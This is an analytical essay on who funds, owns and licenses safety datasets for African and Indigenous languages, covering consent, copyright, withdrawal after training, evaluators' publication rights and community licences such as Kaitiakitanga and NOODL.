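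Other sources of funding exist. The Ford Foundation's *Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* (2025) records $1 million over three years for a cooperative venture of African language startups. The Canadian and British governments fund a network of AI laboratories at African universities. According to IDRC, the network now includes a hub in Cape Town that is meant to represent African priorities in debates about AI safety. These amounts are small compared with AI safety funding in general. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, roughly 70 times the budget of the Lacuna Fund's 2024 language call.

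Nobody has measured how much of the data depends on company money in particular. Researchers could check how many of the teams that narrowly missed a grant built their datasets anyway. The argument that the data depends on company money would be much weaker if most of them did, but strong, at least for projects of that kind, if hardly any did.

### One company in many roles

Industry funding can be a concern even if no funder interferes with any single project. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) examined 78,187 papers on language technology and found that industry's presence among the authors had been steady for years, then grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022. A few companies accounted for most of industry's papers, and companies also funded academics through grants and internships.

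Researchers in such a field may avoid certain questions without anyone telling them to. Google's role in African-language research shows how this could happen. Its philanthropic arm helped found the Lacuna Fund, backed the 2024 call and gave Masakhane's hub $3 million. According to Microsoft, it also took part in evaluating and selecting the LINGUA Africa projects. Google DeepMind supported AfriHate's first author and ran PLACES. Google also makes some of the models that these datasets test.

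A linguist from the ferry people's town might want to document how Google's models handle insults against migrants. Knowing that Google helped fund several of the grants she could apply for, she might propose a speech dataset for clinics instead, even if every panel would have judged her original project fairly. Funding records would not show her change of plan, because no one would have turned her down.

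The concern about funders' influence is plausible but very hard to test. The 180% figure covers language research as a whole, stops in 2022 and measures presence, not influence. For AfriGuard and AfriHate, no public record shows a funder removing a harm category or delaying a result. An anonymous survey asking applicants whether they had changed a topic because of who was paying would probably reveal more than another search through acknowledgements.

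### Who may publish what they find

Some outsiders who test AI models have negotiated rights to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes how the company gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each working within an agreed scope.

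| Who | What they can publish | What others can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| METR staff at Anthropic | Their own reports | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Their own findings | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Teams with Lacuna Fund grants | Their datasets, which they must release | The fund's panel can allow tighter terms |

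Evaluators may also have more control over their methods than annotators. OpenAI says outside laboratories apply their own methods in open-ended tests, whereas AfriGuard's annotators had to choose from ten categories.

The evaluators' independence is limited. The company decides which evaluators get access, and readers can't see what it has removed. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read a version of Anthropic's report with five passages that the public version leaves out. METR tries to mark each conclusion that relies on such private evidence, so readers know which ones they have to take on trust.

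Teams with Lacuna Fund grants are better off than METR in one respect, because they own their data and have a duty to release it. But the organisation that holds the grant owns the data, not the individual annotators, and owning it doesn't give anyone access to a company's unreleased models. No developer is publicly known to have given a language community rights like METR's.

Suppose a developer hires three people from the ferry people's town to test a model before launch, and they find that it writes the teenager's poem, which repeats a local insult. With METR's rights, they could report the problem publicly, even if the company removed the exact prompts. With an ordinary confidentiality clause, they could tell only the company, which could then launch the model unchanged.

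A developer might reasonably argue that annotators who label ready-made prompts are suppliers, and that no business lets its suppliers publish what they learn on the job. The argument is less convincing for red-teamers, who look for failures in a model just as METR does. Companies grant evaluators publication rights partly because outsiders would give little weight to a report that the company could veto. Outsiders have the same reason to doubt a claim that a model is safe in Hausa if the Hausa speakers who tested it can't contradict it.

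Publication rights would need to include a right to keep some things private. Families who have heard the insult "ferry people" all their lives might want developers to know about it, but not want a public file of examples that anyone could copy.

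## Consent forms and licences: who controls the data afterwards

A right to publish would let a red-teamer warn people about a model, but consent forms and licences would still determine who may copy her prompts, train on them or sell them. These documents often fail to separate three different permissions.

Consent to do the work covers reading or writing certain material on certain terms, while consent to later uses covers what happens to the results, such as training a commercial model. Whoever holds the rights to the data decides who may use it and at what price. An annotator might gladly label insults for a university study but object to a company using her labels to monitor people's messages. If the university holds the rights, she may be unable to prevent that use.

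### What three projects arranged

The AfriGuard team (Azime and colleagues) documented consent to the work most fully. Participants signed consent forms after learning that the material could include hate speech, self-harm and sexual content. All contributors signed contracts that stated their pay and the purpose of the data collection. But they don't mention in their ethics statement whether annotators could later withdraw their labels or limit who used them.

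The purpose stated in a consent form can cover many uses. The team used the data to test models and then to train guardrails, refusal detectors and chatbots. It also published the dataset on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, where developers can use it in ways nobody foresaw when the annotators signed. If the Lacuna Fund's standard rules applied, the organisation that held the grant owns the data.

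AfriHate's annotators could quit at any time, and Muhammad and colleagues shared demographic details about them only with their consent. The people who wrote the tweets in the dataset had no such choices, because the team collected their posts through Twitter's data service for academics. The team replaced the user names mentioned in tweets with a placeholder, but anyone who searched for the exact wording of a tweet might still find its author.

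The paper also says that models trained on the data should not remove posts automatically, and that native or near-native speakers should check the results. These are sensible limits, but a statement in a paper doesn't bind a social media company as a contract would.

AfriHate, a hate speech dataset, also shows how annotators' work can be reused for a different task. The team took some of its Swahili tweets from a sentiment dataset, choosing only those that earlier annotators had labelled negative. Those annotators probably wouldn't have minded this use, but their consent to label sentiment can't establish that.

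Google DeepMind signed its contracts for PLACES with universities. The organisers told students and supervisors before recruitment, and again at the start, that they could drop out. Rastogi and colleagues made the prompts and annotations public without personal identifiers, but anyone who wants the images must apply to the research team. Ten of the paper's 16 authors work at Google, so this restriction leaves control of the images mainly with the sponsor rather than the students or their communities.

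| | AfriGuard | AfriHate | PLACES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to the work | Signed forms and contracts | Annotators could quit at any time | Students could drop out at any time |
| Who wrote the text | Grok 3, with corrected machine translations | Twitter users | Students |
| What is public | Scenarios, prompts, answers and labels | Tweets, each annotator's labels and lists of abusive words | Prompts and annotations, with images on request |

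### Who can own a label

Copyright usually belongs at first to the person who wrote the text, so a student who wrote a long prompt for PLACES may hold the copyright in it unless she signed it away. Many of the prompts, such as "masala dose", are only a few words long and probably too short to protect.

AfriGuard's annotators have a weaker copyright claim. They mostly chose labels for text that a model had written, and copyright is unlikely to protect a one-word label such as "unsafe". In the United States, text without a human author has no copyright. The AfriHate team could license its own labels and word lists, but not other people's tweets. Creative Commons, a nonprofit that publishes widely used open licences, warns that its licences cover only rights the licensor has authority to grant.

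*The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, suggests that creators' rights in a dataset may rest on possession or custody as well as ownership. Custody is an attractive basis for rights in a language, because generations of speakers look after it and no one of them is its author. But custody of a file is much easier to prove than custody of a language, so the idea could also favour a commissioner that stores the data.

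The law therefore gives the least protection to annotators' main contribution, which is recognising that something is harmful. A contract could give them rights that copyright doesn't, but they would have to negotiate it before starting work.

### Taking data back after training

AfriGuard's training runs show why consent is hard to withdraw. The team trained the Tiny Aya models on 46,306 examples, four at a time, in 11,577 steps. At each step, software compared the model's answers with the desired ones and slightly adjusted its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each step started from the numbers the previous one had adjusted, so an annotator's example used at step 500 would have influenced the starting point of all 11,077 later steps. No single number in the finished model contains her contribution, so nobody can simply delete it.

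The reliable way to remove an example's influence is to delete the example and train again from the original model. Azime and colleagues could afford to do this because each run needed only one graphics processor. A company that had mixed the data into the training of a very large model would pay much more. The team also can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Researchers are developing "unlearning" methods, which try to reduce the influence without full retraining, but it is difficult to prove that the influence has gone.

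Even fully retraining a model after an annotator withdrew her labels might change very little. AfriGuard's three annotators per language agreed so often that the remaining two would nearly always produce the same answer.

An annotator's withdrawal matters more if she disagreed with the others. If only one AfriHate annotator recognised an insult, deleting her labels would erase the evidence that anyone had recognised it. The right to withdraw protects annotators, but using it can make the record of local harms less complete.

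Organisers can remove a contributor's work only if they can find it. Many PLACES records from Karnataka no longer include the submitter's identity, so a student there could leave the project but might not be able to get all her prompts removed. A commissioner could make withdrawal more realistic by keeping a private list that links contributors to entries, and by giving contributors a few weeks to change their minds before releasing or training on anything.

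### One speaker's consent and a community's claim

A consent form records one person's decision and gives the community that shares her language no veto. If one resident explains "ferry people" to a company, the phrase enters the dataset whether or not her neighbours approve. If she refuses, the company can ask someone else.

It is less clear who should hold such a veto. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, studied African language projects including Masakhane and described communities with distinct and often conflicting interests. Conflict is especially likely over safety data, because some members of a language community can be the source of a harm and others its target. If the town council controlled the data, for example, people who use the insult "ferry people" could help keep that insult out of the data.

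### Guardianship: the Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that also builds language technology, has moved the right to decide how data is used from individuals to a community organisation. Its licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori word for guardianship. The broadcaster's journal article, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, closely links guardianship to self-determination and data sovereignty, a people's authority over its own data.

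Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* exists in several versions for different tools, and the guardian depends on the tool:

- When people give recordings through the Rongo app, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of the data and may train its own models on it.
- When people send data to the Papa Reo language service, Te Hiku Media remains guardian of the service, and whoever submitted the data remains guardian of the processed results.
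- The guardianship of Kaituhi, another of its tools, stays with Te Hiku Media.

In the licence, Te Hiku Media also explains why it rejects simple open access. It says most Māori and other Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from public tools and data, so to open everything would be to "allow ourselves to be colonised digitally in the modern world".

Te Hiku Media calls this a "living license", and in the Kaituhi version it reserves the right to change the terms as it sees fit. It can therefore respond to uses that nobody foresaw, but a person who gives it a recording can't know what the terms will be in ten years. Contributors have to trust the guardian, which may be reasonable when it is a local organisation more than 30 years old, but much less so when it is new.

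A guardian also needs staff to answer requests. Te Hiku Media explains in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) that it is a small team and gives priority to Indigenous communities and those who support them, so a safety researcher with no such connection might wait a long time.

Guardianship of data isn't necessarily meant to produce income. SfTI's *Māori Data Futures Hui*, the record of a 2019 meeting organised by a New Zealand research programme, describes Māori data as a *taonga*, or treasure. The foreword's writer sees no need to fit Māori knowledge into a European economic model only a couple of centuries old.

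### Different duties for different users: NOODL

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) keeps data open but requires more of richer users. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) uses a story based on conversations with African researchers to explain the problem the licence is meant to solve. Four friends and their collaborators build a dataset for 20 African languages. Their funder releases it under CC0, a legal tool that gives up all rights, and a global technology company uses it to build a translation tool that local schools and start-ups can't afford.

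Okorie and Omino, who are legal scholars, developed NOODL in 2024 with other researchers and African dataset creators. Its main terms work as follows:

- Everyone may use and adapt the data if they credit the source and share adapted versions under the same licence.
- Users in Africa and other developing countries owe no further benefit. A country counts as developing unless the World Bank classes it as high-income.
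- Users in high-income countries must also provide a benefit before they use the data. The dataset's provider decides what it is, such as money, access to computers or a part in developing the product.

Tarkowski (2026), in *An experiment in equitable data licensing*, praises the idea behind the licence but finds several weaknesses. His criticisms are somewhat more credible because the Mozilla Foundation commissioned his report and Mozilla projects had supported the licence. He notes that large AI companies in China don't owe the extra benefit, because China isn't classed as high-income, while a small university in Portugal would. He also notes that communities have no clear recourse against a company that breaks the terms.

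Published accounts of the licence differ on commercial use. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may sell what they make from the data only outside those countries. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text. If Okorie and Omino are right, the licence could stop a Kenyan start-up from selling a Dholuo guardrail in Kenya, even though it is meant to help such local businesses.

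As of April 2026, NOODL covered one dataset, DhoNam, a collection of speech in Dholuo, which about five million people speak in Kenya. CIPIT's *NOODL* dates this first use, at Maseno University, to 2025. People who helped create the dataset took part in workshops on how to share it and chose the licence themselves. NOODL's developers also promote a "split sheet", which records each contributor's role and percentage share. It could help prevent the kind of disputes over credit that Ousidhoum and colleagues documented.

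### Esethu, the CARE principles and Karya

The South African laboratory Lelapa AI based its Esethu licence on NOODL but applied the extra duties to users outside Africa. According to Tarkowski, people at Lelapa had argued that power is also unequal within the Global South. The change extends the duties to Chinese companies, but it also gives a researcher in Bangladesh the same duties as one in California. Lelapa first applied Esethu to recordings of isiXhosa speech.

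In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles of collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. "Authority to control" addresses a gap in individual consent by recognising that a people has rights over data about it. But a community would still need a contract, a licence or a law to make a company follow the principles.

Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people to produce language data, has promised contributors further payments when it resells their work. These royalties don't necessarily let contributors refuse later uses, and the amounts depend on sales. If a company paid $3,000 for a safety dataset and 30 annotators shared the whole fee equally, each would receive $100.

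Royalties, like pay per prompt, could narrow the range of harms that prompts cover, because more companies are likely to want prompts about fraud than prompts about an insult used in one town.

| Arrangement | Who decides about later uses | What users owe | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaitiakitanga licence | The guardian, often Te Hiku Media | Whatever the guardian requires | Māori speech and language tools |
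| NOODL | The provider, mostly in advance | Credit and sharing alike, plus a benefit from high-income countries | Dholuo speech |
| Esethu | The provider, mostly in advance | Extra duties outside Africa | isiXhosa speech |
| CARE principles | The people concerned, as a principle | Nothing enforceable without another agreement | Guidance on Indigenous data |
| Karya's royalties | Karya, as the seller | A fee, part of which goes to contributors | Mainly speech and general text |

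None of these arrangements is publicly known to have governed a safety dataset. The closest case is a list of hate speech terms. Okorie and Omino report that NaijaNLP, a Masakhane project, released it under CC BY, an ordinary open licence that allows any use as long as the user gives credit. There is therefore no direct evidence of how community licences affect which harms people record.

### What a licence can't control

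A licence has force only where someone needs permission. Creative Commons says its licences don't govern uses that copyright law already allows, and the same would apply to NOODL wherever its terms rest on copyright alone. Japan and Singapore, for example, have broad exceptions for copying works to analyse data. A company might rely on one of these to train on a NOODL dataset and argue that it owed the community nothing.

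A provider can add a contract that people must accept before downloading the data. The provider then has a claim against anyone who breaks the contract, but usually not against a third party who gets a copy from that person.

Licences can also conflict with one another. Datasets from MakerereNLP, another Masakhane project, carry CC BY-SA, which requires adapted versions to stay under CC BY-SA or compatible terms, while NOODL requires them to stay under NOODL. A team that merged two such collections into one training set for a guardrail might be unable to publish the result without breaking one of the licences. Each new community licence with its own sharing rule makes such conflicts more likely. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026) examines this kind of conflict among datasets for low-resource African languages.

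### The dispute over open release

Some advocates of openness resisted NOODL because they saw it as restricting access to a shared resource. Their case is strong for safety data. Outsiders can recheck AfriHate's outvoted labels only because the team published them. A linguist from the ferry people's town could download AfriGuard, add prompts about the phrase and train a small guardrail on the result. If she first had to ask a guardian or pay a fee, she might never start. Ousidhoum and colleagues' respondents complained that existing datasets for under-served languages often aren't freely available.

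Supporters of community control reply that equal terms don't produce equal results. A company with engineers and computing power can turn an open dataset into a product before local researchers have secured funding. Requiring users of the data to share benefits with the community could pay for the next round of annotation, including harms that no funder had asked for. A veto would also let a community refuse particular uses. For example, a government could use a model that recognises political insults to protect the people they target, but it could also use the model to find and punish critics.

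The case for openness is stronger for safety data than for speech data. In Okorie and Omino's story, residents lose out because they can't afford the translation tool. But if a company uses free data to stop its chatbot from repeating "ferry people", the families benefit even though the company pays them nothing. A company that had to negotiate separately for 50 languages might leave out the smallest, and their speakers would get weaker safeguards.

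Nobody has measured how often that would happen. The concern is less convincing when a company already pays vendors for safety data, since it could pay a community instead.

Funders often require open release, so the popularity of open licences doesn't show that contributors prefer them. Tarkowski also quotes Okorie's observation from a workshop that many language researchers used open licences without fully understanding them. If even researchers are unsure, an annotator who signs a form that mentions "open access" may not realise that a company could sell a product built on her work.

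A mixed arrangement seems best for most safety datasets. Researchers and small local developers could use the data for free, while large companies would pay a published standard fee. A fixed fee would avoid 50 negotiations, but the community would receive income without the power to veto a company's use of the data.

### When the data contains attacks

Safety data also carries a risk that recordings of everyday speech mostly don't, because people can use published attack prompts to attack models. How serious the risk is depends on what the dataset contains. One AfriGuard prompt is a request for a fraudulent email in the name of the UN refugee agency's office in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The dataset pairs it with a refusal, so a reader gets an idea for a scam but not a working email.

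The attacks from the African contest are riskier to share, because they reliably made a model misbehave. Moderators can use AfriHate's word lists to find abuse, but other people can use them to write it, and governments can use them to block posts by keyword.

Publishing the prompts and restricting the images, as the PLACES team did, makes sense when the images are the more harmful part. For text attacks, a team could publish the labels and harmless prompts immediately and hold back the working attacks until developers had had time to respond. Until then, outsiders couldn't fully check the results.

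Someone also has to decide who gets access to restricted material. If the sponsor decides, it could turn away a researcher who wants to criticise its models. A panel that included the universities or the affected community would be more independent, but it would need money and clear deadlines, or its decisions could take too long.

### Can ownership change which harms people label?

Most ownership rights matter only once the labels exist. If the ferry people's town owned AfriGuard, the residents could sell or withhold the dataset, but it would still have the same ten categories and the same prompts from Grok, and the insult would still be missing.

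Ownership can affect what people contribute if they know the terms before they start. A woman who grew up with the insult might describe it to an organisation she trusts to restrict access, but leave it out if she expects anyone to be able to download her account. Another might contribute only if the data will be open, because she wants every developer to see it. Control can also reduce what a dataset contains, as it did when Mohawk community members objected to the use of dead speakers' voices.

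The DhoNam workshops show that contributors can help set the terms of a real dataset. But those contributors decided how to share speech, not which harms to record, so an effect on safety labels is plausible but untested. A blank space for missing harms on AfriGuard's form would have been a more direct way than any licence to get "ferry people" recorded. Once a dataset exists, the most useful right is probably the right to adapt it and publish the result, because the town's residents could then add the phrase without asking the original team.
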